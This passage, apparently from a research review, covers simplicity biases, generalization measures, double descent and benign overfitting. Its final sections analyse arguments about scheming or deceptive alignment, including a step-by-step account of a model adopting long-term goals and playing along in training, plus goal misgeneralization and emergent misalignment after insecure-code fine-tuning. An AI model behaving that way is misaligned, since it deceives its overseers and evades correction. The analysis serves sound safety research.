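Mingard, Rees and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. For simple target functions, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors and typically found functions more complicated than the target. Those with the stronger bias typically found functions simpler than the target. For very complicated targets, both kinds of network did badly. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

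Larger starting weights also change how SGD behaves, as Peleg and Hein found, so the prior might not be the cause. To check this, the researchers predicted the complexity of the learned functions without SGD. They multiplied the prior at each K by the chance that the best functions at that K would fit the training set. The predictions matched the trained networks well. Larger starting weights also led to more test errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the researchers could not calculate the predictions for those datasets.

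The experiments are good evidence that a strong bias towards simple functions matters, but weaker evidence that Kolmogorov complexity is the right measure of simplicity. Lempel–Ziv complexity is only a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, other measures gave similar results, and the image experiments used a different measure, based on how densely the decision boundaries are packed. Skalse himself expects fully connected networks to prefer something close to small circuits.

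### Rankings of generalization measures

Another approach is to train many networks and check which measures predict their generalization gaps. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for seven settings, such as depth and learning rate, which gave 2,187 networks. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training each network at the same loss, because otherwise differences in loss would predict the gap.

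They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks correctly and −1 if it ranks every pair the wrong way round.

| Measure | τ | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound, based on how much each layer can stretch its input | −0.54 | 23% |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | 37% |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 54% |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 69% |
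| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.48 | 74% |
| The true gap with a little random noise added | 0.71 | 86% |

Sharpness, which is how much perturbing the weights raises the training loss, predicted the generalisation gap best among these measures, although a noisy version of the true gap did better. The spectral bound was informative, but it tended to be higher when the gap was smaller, mostly because of how the bound changed with depth.

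Jiang and colleagues knew that such correlations can mislead. A measure that reflected only a network's depth would have had a τ of 0.36, nearly as high as the path norm's. When they varied one setting at a time and averaged the results, the depth measure's score fell to 0.11, while the path norm scored 0.31 and the adjusted sharpness 0.52.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because it can hide complete failures. They argued that a measure that explains generalization should predict well in every setting. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and scored each measure by its worst setting. None did better than a coin flip, and each measure had at least one change whose effect it always got wrong. Most handled changes in training set size well, but all had trouble with changes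 in width and depth.

This standard is strict, since a measure fails if it does badly in even one setting. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope, and they illustrate this with a linear classifier chosen for its large margin. Its weights have the smallest norm among those that give every example a margin of at least 1, and statisticians can use that norm to bound its error. But multiplying the trained weights by 10 makes the bound ten times worse without changing any predictions. The norm results from the data and the training rule, and does not itself cause the low error.

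Later work found similar problems in large networks. Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing. With SGD and a small training set, its path norm was about 100,000. Switching to Adam reduced this to about 0.1, and lowering Adam's learning rate brought it back above 100,000. The test error barely changed throughout. A popular PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but its values for CIFAR-10 were nearly the same as for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which are much easier.

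Zhang and Louis had better results with a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly and rose steadily as the researchers corrupted more labels. This supports measuring simplicity in functions instead of weights. However, they estimated the bound with an infinitely wide network, so the bound can't reflect differences between optimizers or any benefit from learning features.

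*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats sharpness and complexity as two separate numbers, because earlier attempts to combine them into one score had explained little.

The rankings and the experiments on priors address different questions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues distinguish why overparameterized networks generalize at all from why one reasonably good network does better than another. The rankings by Jiang and Dziugaite and their colleagues are mostly about the second question. A measure that fails to predict which network does better could still help explain why overparameterized networks generalize at all.

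### How the measures are related

| Pair | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| λ and description length | Theorem, for large datasets | Code length grows as λ ln n |
| Circuit size and Kolmogorov complexity | Theorem, in one direction | A small circuit is a short description |
| Norm and margin | Theorem, for linear classifiers | The smallest norm at a fixed margin gives the widest boundary |
| Norm and rank | Can conflict | Matrix completion |
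| Frequency and Kolmogorov complexity | Can conflict | Parity |
| λ and Kolmogorov complexity | Can conflict; may correlate in real networks | The two polynomial models |
| Sharpness or path norm and test error | Correlation only | Depends on the training settings |

The link between prior probability and Kolmogorov complexity is less certain. An argument from information theory suggests that a function's probability under random weights is at most about 2^(−aK + b), where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants. Likely functions should therefore be simple, but some simple functions may be very unlikely, because this is only an upper limit. For trained language models, the link Urdshals and colleagues found between estimates of λ and compressibility is also a correlation.

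Conflicting measures of simplicity make two theories rivals only if each theory implies that training minimizes that theory's measure in the same network. Few theorists claim this much about networks in general.

### What a decisive test would look like

Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether deep learning minimizes some precise kind of complexity among functions with low loss. Their candidates are Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size, weight norm "or something else". So far, researchers have given precise answers only for special cases, one of which concerns curvature, which is closely related to sharpness. For several optimizers that use the full training set at each step, a model that adds a penalty on curvature predicts the whole path of training well. But curvature is a property of the weights, and it is unclear why reducing it sometimes improves generalization.

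A decisive test would need training data that several functions fit, chosen so that which function is simplest depends on the measure. For example, researchers could train a network on seven-bit inputs, using only the eight that contain at most one 1. On these, parity gives the same answers as the rule "at least one bit is 1". Both functions have short programs and need six gates, but parity has a much higher frequency. If networks reliably learned the "at least one" rule, frequency would explain the choice and circuit size would not.

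Researchers should also change how a model is parameterized while keeping its set of functions the same, as in the two polynomial models. If training minimizes a property of functions, such as Kolmogorov complexity, it should choose the same function after the change. If λ or the norm matters, it should shift towards x⁴ in the second model. Repeating the test with different optimizers would show whether the preference comes from the architecture.

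How often training finds each function also matters, because a process can prefer short descriptions without always finding the shortest. Suppose two functions fit the data and one has a description three bits shorter. A process that minimizes description length K would find the shorter one every time. One that samples functions with probability 2^(−K) would find it in about eight runs out of nine, so a few hundred runs could be enough to distinguish the two processes.

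## Do the explanations of double descent and benign overfitting compete?

Theorists have used a bias toward simple solutions to explain two findings that seem to contradict older statistical advice. In double descent, test error rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit the training data (the interpolation threshold), then falls again as the model grows further. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training labels perfectly and still predicts new cases well. Researchers have also proposed several other explanations, some of which seem like rivals.

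### How the findings came about

Statistics textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped function of model size. Small models have high bias, so they miss real patterns whatever the training set, while large ones have high variance, so their predictions change a lot between training sets. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and others argued that the U is only the first part of the curve, and named the whole curve double descent. They reported it for neural networks, decision trees and linear regression. Preetum Nakkiran and others then found it in deep networks, with a higher peak when the labels were noisy.

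Double descent was observed before it was named. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back at least to a 1989 paper by Manfred Opper and others. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, suggest that statisticians missed it partly because they often measured error at the training inputs, using fresh noisy labels. All models that fit the training labels exactly make the same predictions at those inputs, so the error can't fall a second time.

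Interest in benign overfitting grew out of the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when it occurs in a linear model.

### A linear model with a peak

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived an exact curve for linear regression. Suppose there are n examples and p independent features, each with variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance 1, and the true weight vector has length 1. If several weight vectors fit the data equally well, the learner takes the shortest, as gradient descent from zero does. With γ = p/n, the excess error (the squared error beyond the unavoidable noise) approaches

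γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and (1 − 1/γ) + 1/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

| γ | Signal missed | Noise fitted | Excess error | Excess error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.90 |

The fitted noise causes the peak. Near γ = 1, the training inputs happen to vary very little in some directions. At γ = 0.9, the smallest variance in any direction is about (1 − √γ)², or 0.0026. The learner needs a very large weight in that direction to fit even a little noise. New inputs vary by the normal amount in that direction, so the large weight produces a large error. At γ = 5, the smallest variance among the directions that the training inputs span is about 1.5, so the learner can fit the noise with small weights.

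The missed signal has a different cause. The learned weights always lie in the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span. With p dimensions in total, this space contains on average n/p of the signal, so the learner misses the remaining 1 − n/p, which equals 1 − 1/γ.

More data can make the predictions worse. With 1,000 features, increasing the number of examples from 200 to 909 lowers γ from 5 to 1.1 and multiplies the excess error by almost ten.

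The second descent is less impressive than it looks. At γ = 5, the minimum-norm solution still has a slightly higher excess error than a learner that always predicts zero, whose excess error is 1. The minimum-norm solution's error falls largely because its weights shrink towards zero. With a signal five times as strong, its excess error in the second descent reaches a minimum of about 3.5, compared with 5 for always predicting zero. But a model with γ below about 0.78 would have an even lower error.

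Hastie and colleagues found a real benefit from extra parameters in a different model, in which every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables. Each new feature helps average out the measurement noise. Beyond the threshold, the error keeps falling as the number of features grows, and is lowest when features far outnumber examples.

### Counting parameters differently

Curth and colleagues argue that the second descent appears only because researchers plot two different quantities on one axis. In Belkin's experiment with decision trees, a single tree first gains leaves until it fits the data. It can't usefully grow further, so the experiment then adds more trees and averages them. Test error is U-shaped or L-shaped in the size of each tree, and it falls steadily with the number of trees. Plotting error against total leaves joins the two curves and produces a peak where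 they meet. Curth and colleagues moved the peak by starting to add trees earlier, and could even remove it.

The switch is less obvious in linear regression. Beyond the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to finding the n main directions of variation in the inputs and fitting one weight to each. Extra features improve those directions but don't add to the number of fitted weights. When Curth and colleagues fitted fewer than n directions, they got a second descent in models that never fitted their training data exactly. A second descent therefore doesn't require interpolation, although the error in the worked example still diverges at γ = 1.

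They also proposed a better count of parameters. Each of their models predicts a weighted sum of the training labels. To find a model's effective number of parameters, they add up the squared weights for each new input, average these sums over the new inputs, and multiply by the number of training examples. A method that averages the labels of the five nearest of 1,000 training examples gives each of the five a weight of 1/5, so it has 1,000 × 5 × (1/5)² = 200 effective parameters. The double-descent curves become U-shaped when test error is plotted against this number.

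For linear regression, this count is the fitted-noise term in another form. If the labels have noise of variance σ², the variance of the prediction is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so the effective number of parameters is n times the prediction variance divided by σ². With 1,000 examples, the effective number is 10,000 at γ = 1.1 and 250 at γ = 5. The variance and effective-parameter explanations therefore can't conflict here. Because variance is one component of error, it is also unsurprising that error looks orderly when plotted against the effective number of parameters. That number is more informative for trees, where the variance formula doesn't strictly apply. Curth and colleagues did not study deep networks.

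### Missing regularization or a missing average?

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights. With the best penalty, the error in the worked example rises smoothly from 0.41 to 0.90 without a peak. The peak therefore comes from fitting the data with too little regularization, and it can be avoided even when p is close to n. The variance and regularization explanations are compatible, because variance causes the peak in an unregularized model and enough regularization prevents it.

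Ridge regression with the best penalty also makes the same predictions as a Bayesian learner whose prior matches the typical size of the true weights. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested the Bayesian version of this explanation on convolutional networks. They trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, so the best possible prediction gives every class a probability of 1/10, for a log-loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Near the threshold, networks trained by SGD had an average loss of 8.659 nats, while an approximate Bayesian average over networks of the same width had a loss of 2.303.

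Cheng and Spiegel derived an upper bound on the test loss as a sum of several terms. One is the unavoidable loss from not knowing the right parameters. It can't fall as the class of models grows, so it can't explain the second descent. Another is the extra loss from using a single fitted model instead of the Bayesian average. They think this term contributes a lot to the peak, but they don't claim that it dominates in every setting, and their sampler may not have reached the true posterior.

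The comparison also changed both averaging and regularization. The Bayesian networks were averaged and had a prior that penalizes large weights, while the SGD networks were single networks with no weight decay. Averaging ordinary SGD networks gives some idea of the effect of averaging alone. With 20% of the labels randomized, averaging 32 networks removed the peak in the error rate. With fully random labels, averaging 16 shrank the peak in the log-loss but did not remove it. Training single networks with a well-tuned weight decay would show the effect of regularization alone.

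### When fitting noise does little harm

Removing the peak doesn't explain benign overfitting, in which the model fits all the noise. Bartlett and colleagues found that the answer depends on the variances v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … of the inputs along their main directions. After removing the k strongest directions, define

rₖ = (sum of the remaining v) / vₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (sum of the remaining v)² / (sum of their squares).

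Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. The harm from fitting noise is then of order σ²(k*/n + n/R), where R is evaluated at k*. This harm is small if there are few strong directions and far more than n weak ones of similar size.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, one direction with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.001. Then k* is 1 and R is 100,000, so noise of variance 1 does harm of about 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011. The weak directions give each training input a nearly unique signature, in which the learner can store that example's noise. A new input has a different signature, so the stored noise hardly affects its prediction. If the signal has strength 1 and lies entirely along the strong direction, the learner misses about 0.8% of it. If all 100,001 directions had equal variance, the noise would also do little harm, but the learner would miss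 99% of the signal.

This arrangement depends on the amount of data. If n grew to 100,000 with the same features, the model would reach its interpolation threshold, and the fitted noise would ruin its predictions.

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the task stays the same and n keeps growing. They call overfitting benign if the test error approaches the best possible value, catastrophic if the predictions end up no better than random guesses (or, in regression, if the error grows without limit), and tempered if the error settles between these extremes. Predicting the label of the nearest training example, for example, leads to tempered overfitting. If the classes are well separated and 20% of the binary labels are wrong, this method gets about 20% of new cases wrong, however much data it has.

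Mallinar and colleagues trained a large ResNet to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, and flipped different shares of the training labels. For each share, the test error settled above zero as the training set grew, and it settled higher when more labels were wrong. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, a network trained until it fitted every label was tempered, while the same architecture trained for a single pass through the data was benign.

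They also derived the size of the effect for kernel regression without a ridge penalty. If the kernel's i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−α) and the noise has variance σ², fitting the noise adds (α − 1)σ² to the error in the limit of infinite data. With α = 1.2, the added error is a fifth of the noise variance. The tangent kernels of fully connected ReLU networks are in this tempered class, and their added error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the dimension of the inputs, so tempered overfitting can look benign on images, which have many dimensions.

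This can happen even if the learner doesn't prefer smooth solutions. Madhow and Wang prove it for randomly chosen networks when some labels are wrong. In their proof, a small network computes the right function, and narrow spikes fit the wrong labels without changing the output for most other inputs.

### Wilson's single explanation

Wilson argues that double descent and benign overfitting are neither mysterious nor specific to neural networks. He attributes both to soft inductive biases, meaning that the learner can express almost any function but is biased toward simpler ones among those that fit the data. His example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. This model fits simple data with a simple curve and uses the higher-order terms only when the data require them, so it can also fit pure noise.

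According to Wilson, PAC-Bayes bounds and similar guarantees already cover this behaviour, because they depend on the solution's prior probability rather than the size of the model class. He cites a bound that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%. For double descent, he reports that larger models in the second descent fit about equally well but compress better, which tightens the bound.

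Wilson's account is a good answer to the claim that overparameterized models must generalize badly, but it explains less about the details. The minimum-norm learner in the worked example has a soft preference for short weight vectors throughout γ > 1, yet its error is 10.1 at γ = 1.1. The preference can't help much there because so few solutions fit the data. At γ = 5 many solutions fit, but preferring short weight vectors doesn't help find the true one when all the features are alike. Bartlett and colleagues' conditions specify when the preference suits the data, which Wilson's account leaves open.

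The bounds are also loose when the labels are noisy. Suppose we replace a fifth of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, so that 18% of all the labels are wrong. A network that fits every label has to encode which ones are wrong and their incorrect classes. This takes about 62,500 bits. Even the sharper form of the compression bound, for networks with no training errors, then allows an error of up to 58% on new labels with the same noise, while the best possible error is 18%. The bound rules out catastrophic overfitting, for which the error would be 90%, but it can't distinguish benign overfitting from tempered overfitting.

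| Explanation | Why is there a peak? | Why does error fall again? | Why does noise do little harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at the threshold | Fitting noise requires huge weights | More directions allow smaller weights | Only far beyond the threshold |
| Effective parameters | Their number peaks too | Their number falls | Not addressed |
| Missing regularization or averaging | Nothing restrains the single fitted model | Not addressed directly | Not addressed |
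| Spectrum of the data | Not addressed directly | Not addressed directly | Weak directions absorb it |
| Soft biases and bounds | Not explained | Simpler solutions become available | Rules out the worst case only |

Most of these explanations are complementary, since they answer different contrastive questions or describe the same variance in different terms. Zhao notes that double descent doesn't contradict the division of error into bias and variance, because it only shows that variance can fall as a model grows.

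### Where the explanations do conflict

Wilson and Curth and colleagues disagree about linear regression. Wilson explains the second descent by a fall in effective dimensionality,

Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + a),

where the hᵢ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions and a is a regularization constant. He writes that this number decreases as parameters are added beyond the threshold. Curth and colleagues had already objected to this measure in 2023, when they discussed a 2020 paper by Wesley Maddox and others, whose account Wilson follows. They pointed out that without regularization (a → 0) it equals the number of directions with any curvature, which stays at n. For 1,000 examples, the worked example gives these values:

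| γ | Curth and colleagues' count on new inputs | Effective dimensionality, a → 0 | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 900 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 250 | 1,000 | 1.05 |

Effective dimensionality can't explain a fall in error from 10.1 to 1.05 if it doesn't change. Fixing *a* at a positive value doesn't help either, because the non-zero curvatures grow as features are added and push effective dimensionality up towards *n*. Curth and colleagues are therefore right about this model. Wilson does show effective dimensionality falling for a ResNet and for a linear model in which each feature is the label plus noise, so his explanation may work for networks or other kinds of features.

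A second conflict, over whether interpolating networks overfit benignly, is partly about what "benign" means. Wilson calls overfitting benign even when accuracy "steadily degrades" as more labels are altered. Mallinar and colleagues would call that overfitting tempered if the degradation persisted with unlimited data. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues doesn't conflict with tempered overfitting, because its conditions may not hold for a given network. But someone who applied it to the animals-and-vehicles ResNet would predict that the effect of wrong labels disappears as the training set grows. Mallinar and colleagues tested this prediction, and the effect did not disappear.

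Missing regularization cannot fully explain these results, because adding a ridge penalty does not always improve on plain interpolation. Hastie and colleagues proved that some ridge penalty does better when the signal has no special relation to the main directions of the inputs, as in the worked example. In their hidden-variable model, however, the best penalty goes to zero when there are far more features than examples, because the measurement noise in the features already acts like a ridge penalty and adding another makes predictions worse. Researchers can test which case applies by tuning the penalty on held-out data and checking whether the best value is zero.

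Theorists also disagree about whether the second descent depends on the optimizer. Zhao attributes it to extra parameters together with a selection rule that favours smooth or short solutions, while Wilson thinks the optimizer's bias isn't necessary. In the worked example, we can replace the minimum-norm solution with a random draw from a Gaussian prior, restricted to weights that fit the data exactly. This is Guess and Check for a linear model. If the prior has the same typical length as the true weights, the draw adds 1 − 1/γ to the excess error, which becomes 10.2 at γ = 1.1, 2.0 at γ = 2 and 1.85 at γ = 5. The second descent still occurs without an optimizer biased towards short weights, which supports Wilson. But gradient descent has a lower excess error at every γ, and the random draw relies on a prior that makes very long weights unlikely.

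### Are single phenomena worth explaining?

Jeffares and van der Schaar, who both worked on the 2023 paper about effective parameters, question the purpose of much of this work in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025). They argue that double descent, grokking and similar effects rarely matter in practice. Double descent generally doesn't appear when developers of language models or vision transformers measure how performance changes with size, probably because ordinary training includes enough regularization. Explaining it in isolation may therefore be no more useful than solving a puzzle.

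They distinguish "narrow ad hoc hypotheses", which fit one phenomenon after the fact, from "broad explanatory theories", which also make predictions about other phenomena. To parody the first kind, they rounded the parameters of some networks and counted how many were prime. The count tracked test performance in both double descent and grokking, but nobody would expect a penalty on prime-valued weights to improve a network. They recommend using such phenomena to test and correct broad theories, such as the account of bias and variance.

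They also answer the objection that nobody can know in advance which explanations will prove useful. They reply that funders and researchers already make such judgements, and that a noisy estimate is better than a random one. This is reasonable, but their own survey gives the objection some support. They credit work on double descent with new heuristics for learning rates and new measures of complexity, and say that much of the practical value came as a by-product. Those results would have been hard to predict when the work began.

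Their claim about practice may also be too broad. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) still studies the effect in generative models, and *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (2026) studies it in simplified engineering simulations. The second title suggests that the peak is a problem to fix for some users.

The distinction between narrow and broad explanations still helps decide which ones compete. A double-descent curve can't tell apart two hypotheses that both fit it, but most of the explanations above make further predictions. The variance explanation implies that ridge penalties and averaging should shrink the peak, and both do. Curth and colleagues used their effective-parameter count, without any test labels, to choose among boosted trees that all fitted the training data, and the one they chose had the lowest test error.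 A count of prime numbers would have to pass the same kind of test to be considered a rival.

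## What predictions about an AI system's goals assume about learning

Double descent and benign overfitting concern errors on new data of the same kind as the training data. We can also ask what goals a system that acts will pursue in situations that training didn't cover. If several goals would lead to the same behaviour in training, the data alone can't determine which one the system ends up with. Predicting the goal therefore requires a theory of how training selects among solutions.

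In 2022, Lauro Langosco and others described an agent they had trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training episodes fixed this.

Scheming, or deceptive alignment, is a harder case. A schemer behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. A competent one would therefore give the same answers in training as a system that shares its developers' goals. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) argues that gradient descent will produce schemers by default. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) puts the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1%. Much of the disagreement is about which solutions training favours.

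### Three arguments and their assumptions

Joe Carlsmith set out the counting argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. The argument is that a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning high reward in training would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to select one. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, which concludes only that we should take the possibility of a schemer seriously because there are many ways to end up with one. Both versions need a measure over solutions, which is a rule for how much each one counts.

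The simplicity argument compares lengths of code. Hubinger pictures a system as a model of the world, a procedure for finding plans, and an objective. Every capable system needs the first two, so the comparison depends on the length of the objective. A system that shares its developers' goal has to store that goal in full. A schemer can store something as short as "gold coins" and work out what its developers want when it needs to. If the schemer's code is 10 bits shorter, a preference for short code favours it by about 1,000 to 1. Hubinger thinks developers could probably overcome a gap of that size, but not one of 10,000 bits without fundamentally changing how they train models. He doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

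This argument holds only if code length is the right measure of simplicity. Belrose and Pope point out that networks prefer low-frequency functions, whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that nobody is testing it any more, so scheming looks complicated when simplicity is measured by frequency.

The speed argument also counts against scheming, because a schemer has to work out each time that playing along serves its goal, and this takes extra computation. The argument assumes that training penalizes computation. Hubinger notes that a network's size usually sets a hard limit on computation rather than a gradual penalty, so the extra steps may not be penalized if they fit within that limit.

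He also doubts that developers would want a stronger penalty, because he thinks fast solutions generalize badly. His evidence is double descent, in which the smallest network that fits the training data has the worst test error. This evidence is weak because the number of parameters is only a rough proxy for computing time, and enough regularization can remove the peak in test error without making the network larger.

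### Does the path matter?

Hubinger considers two possibilities. If training is highly path-dependent, small differences early on can lead to very different systems. He cites copies of BERT, an early language model, that sometimes generalized quite differently after fine-tuning on the same data. If path dependence is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same solution. His evidence for this includes grokking and the similarity that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling. The simplicity and speed arguments belong to the second case. For the first, he describes a sequence of events:

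1. Early in training, the system acquires rough proxies for its developers' goal, such as "go right".
2. Training then improves the proxies and the system's knowledge of the world together, because each brings diminishing returns.
3. Eventually the system knows more about what its developers want than its proxies reflect.
4. Gradient descent can close this gap by perfecting the proxies, by making the system look up what its developers want, or by turning the proxies into long-term goals.
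5. The change to long-term goals is the shortest. A system that wants gold coins for ever has a reason to use everything it knows about its developers' wishes to do well in training.

The crucial last step is a claim about which change to the weights lowers the loss fastest. Hubinger supports it with an informal argument, not a measurement or a calculation.

The split resembles the dispute over whether the optimizer or the volume of parameter space selects the solution, but an answer to one question doesn't settle the other. The max-margin theorem describes a strong bias of the optimizer, but gradient descent reaches the same classifier from every starting point. Random sampling follows no path, and two draws can still produce different solutions. So different results across repeated runs don't show that early accidents decided the outcome, and matching results don't show that volume did.

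### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that the counting argument would also prove that networks can't generalize, although trained networks do. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new inputs, so there are "more" networks that overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit those 992 sums has about 430 million digits. The share of these functions that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute.

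In their view, the mistake is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Joseph Bertrand's chord paradox. Suppose we draw a random chord across a circle. The probability that it is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we pick its end points at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole disc. A "random chord" has no definite meaning until we specify how to choose it, and the same is true of a "random goal".

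Defenders of the counting argument reply that we should count parameter settings or programs, not functions. Far more of these produce a simple function than a complex one, so this count predicts that networks generalize. A table of the answers to the 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, while a program for addition might take a few hundred. If each extra bit halves a function's weight, addition gets far more weight than the table.

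This reply seems right, but it changes the argument. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting still adds once goals are weighted by simplicity. Another answered that counting and weighting by simplicity are equivalent. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and if random bits complete the shorter string, the result will almost always be a goal other than helpfulness.

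### A toy case

A small example shows when this works. Suppose a system has 10 switches and therefore 1,024 possible settings. Two kinds of goal fit the training data. One is to collect coins, and the other is to collect coins until training ends and then pursue one of 32 private aims.

In the first design, the system collects coins whenever two particular switches are off, regardless of the other eight, so 256 settings lead to coin collecting. Having a private aim requires five switches to be set correctly, and the other five determine the aim, so 32 settings lead to a private aim. In the second design, collecting coins requires six correct switches and having a private aim requires only three. Of the remaining seven switches, five determine the aim and two have no effect.

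| What we count | Coins | Private aims | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, in either design | 1 | 32 | 32 to 1 for private aims |
| Settings, first design | 256 | 32 | 8 to 1 for coins |
| Settings, second design | 16 | 128 | 8 to 1 for private aims |
| Settings, second design, halved for each of four extra steps of computation | 16 | 8 | 2 to 1 for coins |

In the first design, counting functions and weighting them by volume give opposite answers. The number of private aims doesn't change their total volume, because twice as many aims would each get half as many settings. That volume depends on how many switches have to be right before the system has any private aim at all. For a real system, the answer depends on whether the machinery for having a long-term aim and acting as the developers want takes less to specify than the developers' goal does.

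Hubinger assumes that any sufficiently capable system already has most of that machinery, so he treats it as requiring nothing extra. Belrose and Pope think a trained network is unlikely to have a separate "slot" for its goal. They think it learns many context-dependent habits, which people may or may not summarize as a goal. If they are right, goals are the wrong thing to count, just as choosing a random midpoint may be the wrong way to pick a random chord.

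In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one reader argued that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space we might choose. The author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and that most DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, yet natural selection made legs common. We can't conclude much from an outcome's small share of the possibilities until we know how strongly the process selects for it.

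### Simple and misaligned solutions in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory provides a definite measure, the Bayesian posterior. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply it to a choice between a simple, misaligned solution and a complicated, aligned one that fits the data slightly better. As in the earlier free-energy comparison, the posterior puts more probability on the simple solution until there are enough examples. Even data that perfectly specify the intended behaviour may therefore fail to produce it if there are too few examples.

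More data doesn't necessarily help against a schemer that fits the training data as well as the alternative does. The preference between the two then depends only on the difference in their learning coefficients, λ, and it grows with the number of examples, n. Ten times as many examples multiply the odds in the schemer's favour by 100 if its λ is lower by 2, and multiply the odds against it by 100 if its λ is higher by 2.

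We can't tell from the theory which of the two has the lower λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that shortcuts will often be simpler than human values, but λ depends on how the architecture represents each solution. They also acknowledge that SGD need not find the solutions that the posterior favours. As evidence that SGD can behave like the posterior, they cite a 2025 study by Liam Carroll and others of transformers learning linear regression. Training first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to one with a higher λ, as the posterior would with more data.

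### Choosing training data to select a solution

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to use λ to control which solution training finds. Their networks had to decide whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A network could fit every training example either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

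Wang and Murfet estimated how much λ would rise for each rule if a given training example got extra weight. They then generated more examples of the kinds that affected the two rules differently. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses. "Almost equal" strings have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Both rules reject all these strings, so adding them doesn't directly favour either rule. They trained 100 networks on each dataset.

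| Training data | Average accuracy on the strings left out |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

With the extra "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. Both changes went in the predicted direction, but the one from the "almost equal" strings happened for an unexpected reason. Those strings should have raised λ for the counting rule, but λ fell for both rules, and further for the nesting rule.

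The experiment shows that examples on which two solutions agree can still change which one training selects. It is weaker evidence that the posterior determines the selection, because the "almost nested" strings might reward a network early in training for counting, which would be an effect of the optimizer. The method also needs trained networks that already implement each rule, and developers wouldn't have these for a goal they had never observed.

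### Why does narrow fine-tuning have broad effects?

The most relevant evidence from large language models concerns emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and others reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Such answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions and 6% of responses to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

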